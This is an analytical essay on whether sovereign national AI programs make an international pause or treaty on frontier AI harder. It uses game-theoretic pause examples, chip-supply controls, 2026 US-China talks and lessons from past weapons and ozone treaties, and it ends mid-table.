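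Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI-assisted campaigns they reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also suggest that AI may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A ministry in that position may gain more from hiring people to install the fixes than from a better model that finds more flaws.

### When a foreign model would do

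Temporary access to a foreign model can be enough to search existing software for vulnerabilities, because the fixes remain after the access ends. Getting access quickly matters more than owning the model, and an institution that waits months, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did for Mythos 5, loses much of the benefit. A country responding to an attack needs a model that nobody else can switch off partway through, so it could keep an open model on its own servers as a fallback. Sorting security logs, deciding which fixes to install first and reviewing ordinary code do not require a frontier model.

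Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of open models instead of relying on a website for them. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and China could also stop its companies from publishing new ones.

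Secret work is harder with a foreign supplier. A defence ministry that sent its code to an American company's servers would reveal its weaknesses to the company. Running a licensed model in the ministry's own secure data centre would avoid this, but few developers may want to hand over weights they consider dangerous. This arrangement would also create another copy of the weights that could be stolen, although it would not create another developer.

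A national frontier model would be a real defensive gain for governments that need the very best models, cannot send their data abroad and do not trust any promise of access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare these governments to Europe when it built the Galileo satellite navigation system, because the United States, though an ally, could have denied it GPS. The comparison explains why allies duplicate each other's technology, but a thief could copy a frontier model, unlike a satellite navigation system. A government could reduce this danger by keeping its model unpublished and letting only a few security teams use it. It would then give up most of the economic benefits that usually help to justify the cost, since its hospitals and companies would still be using someone else's AI.

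## Whether more programs make international agreement harder

A national AI program could make international agreement harder even if it never led a rival to speed up or leaked a dangerous model. Each capable state adds a party for negotiators to satisfy and more data centres for inspectors to visit, and its refusal to join could make the agreement fail for the others. But an agreement to limit frontier AI needs only the states that can reach the frontier, currently the United States and China.

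### Why numbers matter

Economists call something a public good if everyone can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI safety. If one country spends money or slows its AI development to prevent a disaster, every other country is safer too. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, letting others make the sacrifice.

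The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free-riding gets worse as a group grows. In a small group, one member may gain so much from a public good that it will provide the good alone, and Olson called such a group "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might act this way on AI, for example by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect everyone else. But they warn that great powers acting without coordination could provoke more racing.

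A pause in AI development is more fragile than most public goods. Pollution cuts by ten countries make the air cleaner even if an eleventh country doesn't join them. But if ten countries stop training a dangerous kind of model and an eleventh trains it anyway, the ten have at best delayed the danger, and they have given the eleventh the lead.

No world government can make states keep their promises, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that such an agreement can keep many members only when cooperation gains them little over acting alone. When the gains are large, countries are more tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' cooperation. Barrett studied pollution, where a country that stays out saves money. A country that stays out of an AI agreement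 might also win the race, which adds to the temptation to leave, although the country could suffer from a disaster it causes, which reduces that temptation.

Checking compliance also gets harder as more states take part. If every state insists on inspecting every other, two states need one inspection arrangement and six need fifteen. A shared inspectorate would avoid most of this, but it would still have to visit every relevant site. CNAS counts roughly 110 infrastructure projects outside the United States and China. Most, such as the University of Cape Town's shared servers, are too small to train a frontier model, so a treaty could exempt projects below a set size.

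*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that prohibitions on dangerous AI have to be international because developers can usually get around a local one by moving. Each new country with large data centres and experienced engineers would give them another place to go.

Fear of a holdout already shapes the debate. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded by citing Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the statement appeared. Critics of a pause can therefore already cite a Chinese holdout, whatever middle powers do.

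### Who has to sign

Few countries could build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) expects the first such project to cost so much that only rich states with control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could undertake it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that a deal between the United States and China would be enough. The two countries could bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work until it posed no threat, using economic sanctions if necessary.

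The number of states that have to sign a pause depends on how long it lasts. Suppose states A and B are level at the frontier, C is six months behind, and D, E and F are two years behind. Any state outside the agreement keeps advancing at its old pace. If A and B want to pause for three months, they can ignore everyone else, because C will still be behind when they resume. A one-year pause has to include C, and a three-year pause has to include all six.

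If the leading country stops, a follower may take longer to catch up than the time it is behind. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind and relies heavily on the leader's ideas needs a year. It needs less time if it can buy much more compute, so negotiators would have to look at a country's plans for compute as well as its current models.

Under the 2025 proposal for an agreement, the pause would last until the critical problems of controlling superintelligence are solved. Over such a long period, many states that are now harmless could gain dangerous AI capabilities. An agreement between two powers would then have to cover other states too, and the two would have to decide what to do if a country such as India refused to join. Sanctions might work against a small state, but against several large economies with their own models they would be costly and might fail. More national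 programs might therefore make an agreement much harder to keep in force, even if they made little difference to signing it.

### A pause among two, three and six states

The next example uses invented numbers to show how the temptation to leave an agreement depends on the number of capable states. All the states start in equal positions. If they pause until safety research catches up, they equally share benefits worth 100 points. If they race, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing and a 60 percent chance that one state takes all 100 points.

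A state can also leave the pause secretly. If its head start proves decisive, it wins the race, though the risk of disaster remains. Otherwise the other states find out, and all of them race with an equal chance of winning. Each month of undetected work adds ten percentage points to the chance that the head start is decisive.

| | Two states | Three states | Six states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's share if the pause holds | 50 | 33 | 17 |
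| Each state's expected result in an open race | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected result of leaving with a decisive head start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Undetected months needed before leaving pays | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

A state that leaves the pause and goes undetected for three months can expect 39 points in a group of two, 32 in a group of three and 25 in a group of six. It does better to stay in a group of two or three, but to leave a group of six. Inspectors who can find a secret training run within three months could therefore protect a pause among two or three states, but not among six.

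An existing lead also changes the answer. In a group of two, a state that is six months ahead needs less than one month of undetected work to gain from leaving the pause. In a larger group, it would reject an equal share, because it could expect 44 points from openly racing two rivals or 40 from racing five. The others could still keep it in the pause by offering it a larger share, since the pause is worth 100 points in total and the race only 60. A state that is six months behind would have to work secretly for half a year just to catch up. Inspectors should therefore watch the leaders most closely, and a program that is a year or more behind makes a short pause little harder to agree, even if it has to sign.

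The number of states matters less if governments fear the disaster itself. If each state would lose another 50 points in a disaster, in addition to missing the prize, no head start would make leaving worthwhile in a group of two that start out even. A group of three could tolerate 8.3 months of undetected work, and a group of six could tolerate 5.3 months. Six states that fear the disaster might therefore keep a pause almost as well as two that do not.

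People disagree widely about how much a one-month lead in AI would matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead would keep growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner holds that a lead of only months could then decide the outcome. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to transform the economy without letting any state overpower the others. A government that believed this would see little to gain from cheating on a pause in AI development, but also less reason to agree to one.

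### Belfield's argument about chips

Negotiators might be able to keep the number of developers small by controlling the chip supply. Belfield argues that this supply is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls among nuclear suppliers, covers goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies.

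Large training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Hardly any company could afford such a run, which would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

Belfield proposes to use this concentration in a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would first get a unique identity in a registry. In later stages, chips would be tracked from owner to owner, checked through random audits and built with security features in the hardware. Countries that refused to comply would lose access to the chips they needed to benefit from refusing.

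Most national computing programs leave this arrangement intact because they buy their chips from Nvidia, which adds customers without adding suppliers. They may strengthen it, since a country that has built its AI plans around imported chips has more to lose if the imports stop. But chips that are already installed keep working, so the threat of a cutoff is strongest against a program that needs to keep growing to stay near the frontier. An agreement would also most need to restrain that kind of program.

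A few successful national chip industries would do more damage to Belfield's plan than dozens of new computing centres. A country that could make its own advanced chips would no longer need to accept safeguards in order to import them, and it could supply other countries that reject the safeguards. China is the obvious example. According to Asia Times, the Chinese consensus is that further American curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The EU wants more chip production too. However, replacing the leading suppliers would take much longer than filling a data centre with their products.

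A country can also use chips it does not have by renting access to them remotely. In November 2026, Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Experts said this closed a loophole that had given users access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best products (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). More national data centres would mean more places to rent computing power. An agreement would have to make all of them report large customers, much as Belfield wants American companies to report large foreign jobs on their cloud services.

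Belfield's argument depends on progress continuing to require ever more compute in a few very large data centres. Belfield acknowledges that much better algorithms or new ways to spread training over many sites would weaken it. Some supporters of sovereign AI are working on ways to spread training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* praises a project by France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol that lets separate national centres train a model together while each keeps control of its own data. If this worked at the frontier, a group of countries could divide a forbidden training run among several centres, each too small to attract attention.

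### Where diplomacy stands

At the end of 2026, the United States and China were talking about AI risks but had not announced any limits on training. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of AI safety talks. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the talks because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

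The two presidents met again in Washington in September. They agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new Super Intelligence Dialogue was to meet by November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then said the dialogue would take place in Shenzhen, where the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

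Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach report. An alert channel could stop an accident from becoming a conflict, and shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on what is dangerous, but neither would slow a developer down.

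The United Nations process includes far more countries but requires less of them. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. Recurring themes included protecting human rights and children, and the gap between countries with and without AI. According to the co-chairs, as summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, differences in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and benefit from AI.

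Many governments at the UN want more national AI capacity. They would see a treaty that capped everyone's compute as preserving the existing gap, while one that covered only the largest training runs would leave most of them room to grow. Chatham House warns that because the UN seeks consensus, its agreements tend to be weak enough for everyone to accept.

The international AI summits have moved away from safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 focused on safety, but that at the Paris summit in February 2025, governments and companies announced huge investments, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Four months later, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes much of the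 change to the Trump administration, but also to competition between countries, lobbying and evidence that AI makes money.

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and three other heads of leading laboratories supported him: Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed American legislation that might make a laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. A delay that short matters mainly to a country with a rival less than three months behind. No national program outside the United States and China is that close, so the existing programs in other countries give the US government no good reason to reject the proposal.

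### Whether sovereign programs are the obstacle

No official in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting or in Castillo and Kurtenbach's report on the wider summit names other countries' AI programs as an obstacle to agreement. This is only weak evidence that the programs don't make agreement harder. The two governments are not yet discussing limits strict enough for a third country to undermine, so their officials have had little reason to complain about other countries.

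Chatham House blames the deadlock mainly on the two leading powers. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to restrain them through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Both problems would remain even if every other country closed its AI program.

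Chatham House gives middle powers a smaller share of the blame for the failure. They worry about losing access to frontier technology and falling behind economically, which has made them less interested in strict rules. A national program could reduce that worry and make a government more willing to support limits, but it could also give the government a company to protect.

France shows how the second effect can work. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. It argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete in the AI race. In the meantime, Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus thinks this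 connection makes the reversal easier to understand.

The case does not prove that Mistral caused the reversal. ChatGPT had appeared during the same period, and much richer companies were lobbying too. Mistral was also a private company that the government wanted to succeed, not a state laboratory. But many sovereign AI programs also back a domestic company. South Korea plans to own shares in one, which would give its negotiators a similar reason to resist rules that might hurt the company. France was far from leading the AI race in 2023, so a program can affect its government's position on regulation long before the program can compete for the lead.

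### How capable middle powers could help

Middle powers might use their AI capacity to push the United States and China towards an agreement. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect countries with strong models to have more weight in negotiations and to be able to prevent the two leaders from writing the rules alone. Their memo gives no example of a country that has used an AI model this way, so the claim remains a prediction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) discusses Anton Leicht's critique of how supporters of middle-power AI governance expect to bring about change.

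A country can have influence without a frontier model. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs. If Belfield is right that control over chips is the best way to govern AI, the governments of such places already have something that both leading powers want. They could make continued supply depend on progress in arms control, though they would risk retaliation.

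Middle powers could also help with verification. China objects to letting outsiders see its weights and training methods, and would presumably object most to Americans. Inspectors from a country that neither side regards as a serious rival might be more acceptable, especially if they only checked how much computing a data centre was doing. Belfield suggests that an International AI Agency could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, whose members include Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore. People who had trained large models would be better at recognising a hidden run, so a modest national program would give a country's inspectors useful experience, though a program near the frontier would make the country a less neutral host for the agency.

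The network has weakened since Belfield wrote. Kraus notes that in 2025 the United States renamed its institute and also tasked it with protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. Without U.S. support, the other institutes could develop inspection methods but could not use them on most of the world's frontier developers.

In a more direct bargain, a middle power would promise not to build a frontier model, and the United States or China would guarantee it access to theirs. The middle power would avoid a large expense, and the leading power would have one fewer potential rival. Belfield's chip agreement similarly offers advanced hardware to countries that accept oversight.

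A capable program helps here, because nobody will compensate a country for giving up something it could not have done anyway. But this also gives governments a reason to get close to the frontier just so that they can be compensated for stopping. If several did so at once, they would make the race worse while seeking the best terms for leaving it. Whoever offers the compensation would also have to make a believable promise, which the American order of June 2026 has made harder for Washington.

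### Pooled programs and the race

Several middle powers could combine their programs. In the blueprint, Yoshua Bengio and 28 co-authors say they think a joint project could build frontier models even though no member could keep up alone. They compare it to Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Figures from Abecassis and colleagues show why pooling AI resources is attractive. In October 2025, the known AI computing clusters in the six G7 countries other than the United States had the combined power of 79,000 H100 chips. China's had the power of 231,000 and America's 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would rise in cost from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The cost of training does not depend on how many people will use the model, so ten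 countries can split it and each run the finished model at home. They can also share scarce researchers. Of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Pooling national programs would reduce their number but could add a competitor at the frontier. Ten national projects that are years behind the frontier put almost no pressure on the leaders. A joint project that overtook the runner-up would leave the leader less room for caution. The hope in the blueprint is that such a project could "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier". If it succeeded, the United States and China would have to include a third party in any long pause. In the example above, adding a third capable party cuts the time inspectors have to find a secret run from 6.7 months to 3.3.

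Whether pooling is worse than separate national programs depends on how capable those programs would have become. If they would all have stayed weak, pooling adds a contestant. If four of them would have reached the frontier, pooling leaves three capable parties instead of six, and inspectors have 3.3 months to find a secret run instead of 1.3. Judging by the compute figures, most middle powers would probably have stayed weak, so critics of an AI race should usually worry about the choice between a strong joint project and several weak national ones.

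A joint project would be more likely to calm the race if its members closed their own frontier projects when they joined. Otherwise governments would fund a common laboratory while still protecting their national champions, and an agreement would have to cover both. Aiming to stay some distance behind the leaders would also help. A model a year behind the frontier would protect members against a complete cut-off and give American and Chinese developers little reason to hurry.

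In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues argue against following from behind, which they say gets more expensive over time and makes the whole economy less efficient. They think followers would probably fall further behind if AI could assist or outdo the best AI researchers. They also expect governments to stop the release of open models once these become dangerous, leaving followers with less to copy. If they are right, members would be least willing to pay for a project that follows from behind, even though that version is the safest for the race.

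A joint project near the frontier could still reduce the danger if its members were ready to stop when the leaders did. Abecassis and colleagues point out that it would not need to pursue quick profits and could spend more on making AI reliable. It would also be hard to run secretly, because many governments would know what it was doing. But it would need a clear way to decide on a pause. The blueprint recommends letting appointed managers act quickly under the supervision of member states, to avoid long searches for consensus. Managers who can order chips quickly may still lack the authority to sign an arms control agreement. If every member had a veto over stopping, other powers would have to negotiate with ten governments to pause one laboratory.

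Other powers' reactions would also depend on the project's declared purpose. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that such cooperation need not be hostile to the leading powers. It cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which American institutions work with others on large models for science. That group is not trying to overtake American companies, so its good relations with them are weak evidence of how Washington would treat a real competitor. Under the blueprint, the project is also meant to strengthen its members' military capabilities. Washington might accept this from allies, but Beijing could see the project as a second Western competitor and respond by speeding up its own AI development.

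The United States could probably stop such a project in its early years by refusing to sell it chips. The project would be a less dangerous competitor while it depended on American hardware, but the threat of a cutoff would also encourage its members to develop their own. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this dependence would require a parallel investment in semiconductors. If Washington wants to be able to use chip supply to enforce a future agreement, it has reason to guarantee the project a supply of chips in return for inspections and a promise to join any pause.

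A joint project could also break up. A member that left during a pause might take trained staff and a copy of the model with it, and could claim that only the consortium had agreed to pause. The founding treaty could prevent this by binding each member separately, including for a period after it leaves.

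## What past treaties show about binding state programs

If governments can bind their own programs more easily than they can bind private firms, earlier treaties should show some sign of it. The Biological Weapons Convention restrains weapons work done mostly by states. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers government arsenals and private factories, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers public and private reactors. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had to change what a small number of chemical companies made.

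### Biological weapons: a promise without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced the end of the US offensive biological weapons program. The US destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, before any treaty required it to. The program belonged to the state, and the work stopped on the president's order, as the treaty argument implies it would.

Britain then proposed an international ban, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Washington and Moscow cut on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. States began signing the convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. It now has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

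Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and Article II requires them to destroy any they have. The treaty defines the forbidden material by its purpose. A party may keep microbes and toxins if it can justify their types and quantities for protective or other peaceful uses, so the same tank of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

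Tuzmukhamedov, in a commentary on the Biological Weapons Convention, contrasts it with the NPT of the same period. The NPT relied on an existing inspectorate, while the biological convention did not create one. A party that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. Seven or eight of them were reserve factories that together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

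Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the cover was convincing because the Soviet Union had a large, genuine civilian industry that used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein. Biopreparat looked like part of that industry, but it reported to a directorate of the Ministry of Defence.

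An outsider could have told a vaccine plant from a weapons plant only by entering it, taking samples and reading the records, and the treaty gave nobody the right to do so. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, including that the program would very likely stay secret. Inspections might therefore have discouraged the expansion as well as exposed it, though inspectors would have struggled because the equipment has so many innocent uses.

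Without inspections, the Soviet Union also could not reliably confirm that the United States had stopped. A Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program was continuing in secret. Zilinskas thinks this distrust was an important influence on the decision to expand. Leitenberg is more doubtful, even though American agencies had for a time used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden program.

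Western governments had clues. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed 66 people by the official count. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. In its 1984 compliance report, the United States accused Moscow of running an offensive program, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* describes. But outsiders learned the program's full size only after the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain in 1989.

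The next few years are evidence against the idea that a government can stop its own laboratory simply by ordering it to. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the program and denied it, while his military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program existed and promised to abolish it. He apparently believed that a decree would be enough, but the officers who ran the program kept their jobs.

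Russia agreed in September 1992 to let British and American visitors into its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid opened the Biopreparat sites, which converted to civilian work, while the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

Parties to the convention have tried since the 1990s to add the missing checks. One attempt collapsed in 2001, and a working group set up in 2022 took up the subject again. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 the group had settled or nearly settled 93.5 percent of its draft report, with only five working days of talks left, in December. But the draft's passages on verification mostly concern what future discussions might cover.

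### Chemical weapons: inspected arsenals and inspected companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its parties must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, destroy the weapons, and close or convert the factories. They must also admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the American Chemical Society, the inspectors check whether a state's declarations are accurate, make sure weapons leave storage only for destruction, and constantly monitor the destruction.

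Eight states declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) reported that inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 metric tonnes of chemical weapons. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, counts 74 former weapons factories destroyed and 23 converted to peaceful uses. It also counts 3,518 inspections of chemical weapons sites by the end of August 2025.

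Russia and the United States, which owned most of the weapons, both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. But inspectors could see what remained, so other governments had less reason to suspect that the delays were cheating.

States apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to private companies through national law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act requires companies, universities and individuals that work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government information and to let inspectors from the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty, check it. Anyone making or keeping the most dangerous chemicals needs a licence. Officials contact about 350 organisations a year for the required data, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

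Inspectors treat a plant according to the chemicals it makes, regardless of who owns it. The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015). The agreed budget provides for 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. That is a small share of the several thousand industrial sites governments have declared, so the system relies on companies expecting a visit at some point.

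Governments committed the known violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, and the OPCW removed and supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of its chemical weapons, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons program turned out to be unreliable. In April 2021, the other parties voted to suspend Syria's rights under the treaty until it resolved 19 outstanding questions about the declaration, as The Trench's *OPCW* reports. In March 2026, after a change of government in Damascus, a UN official told the Security Council that Syria might have been required to declare at least two more sites, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

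The US State Department has concluded that Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons program. It also says Russia used chemical weapons against the former intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Russia denies this. If the finding is right, Russia kept a small secret capability while destroying a huge declared arsenal in front of inspectors.

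Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party that suspects a violation can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. No party did so in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because an accusation that turns up nothing hurts the accuser diplomatically. The treaty has worked much better on weapons that states admitted having than on weapons they hid.

### Nuclear weapons: accounting for the material

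The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise under Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. In return they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

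Under IAEA safeguards, a state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, seal containers and install cameras. Article III covers all peaceful nuclear activity in a member's territory or under its control, so the rules apply equally to a private Japanese power company and a state-owned reactor. The agency signs its agreement with the government, which has to make the company cooperate.

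Iraq exposed the weakness of this method. It joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year. Meanwhile the government ran a secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. On routine inspections, the inspectors could visit only the places where Iraq said it kept nuclear material, and the declared material was largely there. Outsiders learned the scale of the program in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council imposed far more intrusive inspections.

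In 1997, the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more kinds of sites and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. It binds only states that choose to accept it.

North Korea shows that inspectors can find evidence of a violation and still be unable to stop a weapons program. It joined the NPT in 1985 but let inspectors in only in 1992. Within months, their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, declared its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

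The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The member must give its reasons to the Security Council. Tuzmukhamedov notes that this rule was copied in the Biological Weapons Convention. A state that leaves either treaty keeps the knowledge it gained as a member.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The nine are the five powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT); India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea. The treaty probably helped keep the number down, because its safeguards gave neighbours a reason to believe each other. But American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and the fear of sanctions also helped, and nobody can say how many states would have built weapons without the NPT.

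The NPT kept most other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it did much less to restrain the programs that already existed. The two largest arsenals kept growing for years after the treaty took effect in 1970, and the later cuts came mostly from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow.

### The ozone layer: a few companies and their customers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

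At first, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and halve it by 1999. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out by 1996, gave developing countries more time, and set up a fund to help pay their costs. Governments met these limits by regulating producers and importers. In the United States, where five companies made CFCs, the Environmental Protection Agency gave each company a shrinking production allowance.

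The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectorate for factories. Each government reports its country's production, imports and exports every year, and a committee follows up on states that miss their targets. The strongest pressure came from trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers.

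DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for more than a decade. In 1986, an American industry group it belonged to began supporting international limits, and in March 1988 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The evidence that CFCs damaged the ozone layer had become much stronger, and the company's interests had also changed.

American firms expected their own government to act, and a worldwide rule would stop European competitors from undercutting them. DuPont was also well placed to develop substitutes, which would cost more than CFCs and find few buyers while CFCs remained legal. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its sales, so it could give them up without endangering the company. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered. The protocol could succeed without defeating the producers because it could leave the largest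 of them better off than separate national bans would.

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. But Russia, whose plants had belonged to the Soviet state, missed the 1996 deadline, and smugglers sold CFCs in the United States and Europe in the 1990s. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Atmospheric measurements served in place of inspections in this case, but it took about six years for them to reveal the increase.

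### Ownership or verifiability?

For a fair comparison, the table separates what governments declared from what they hid.

| Activity | Who ran it | How visible it was | Checks | Did the parties comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | States | Low, because the sites resembled ordinary laboratories and drug plants | None on site | The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a vast scale |
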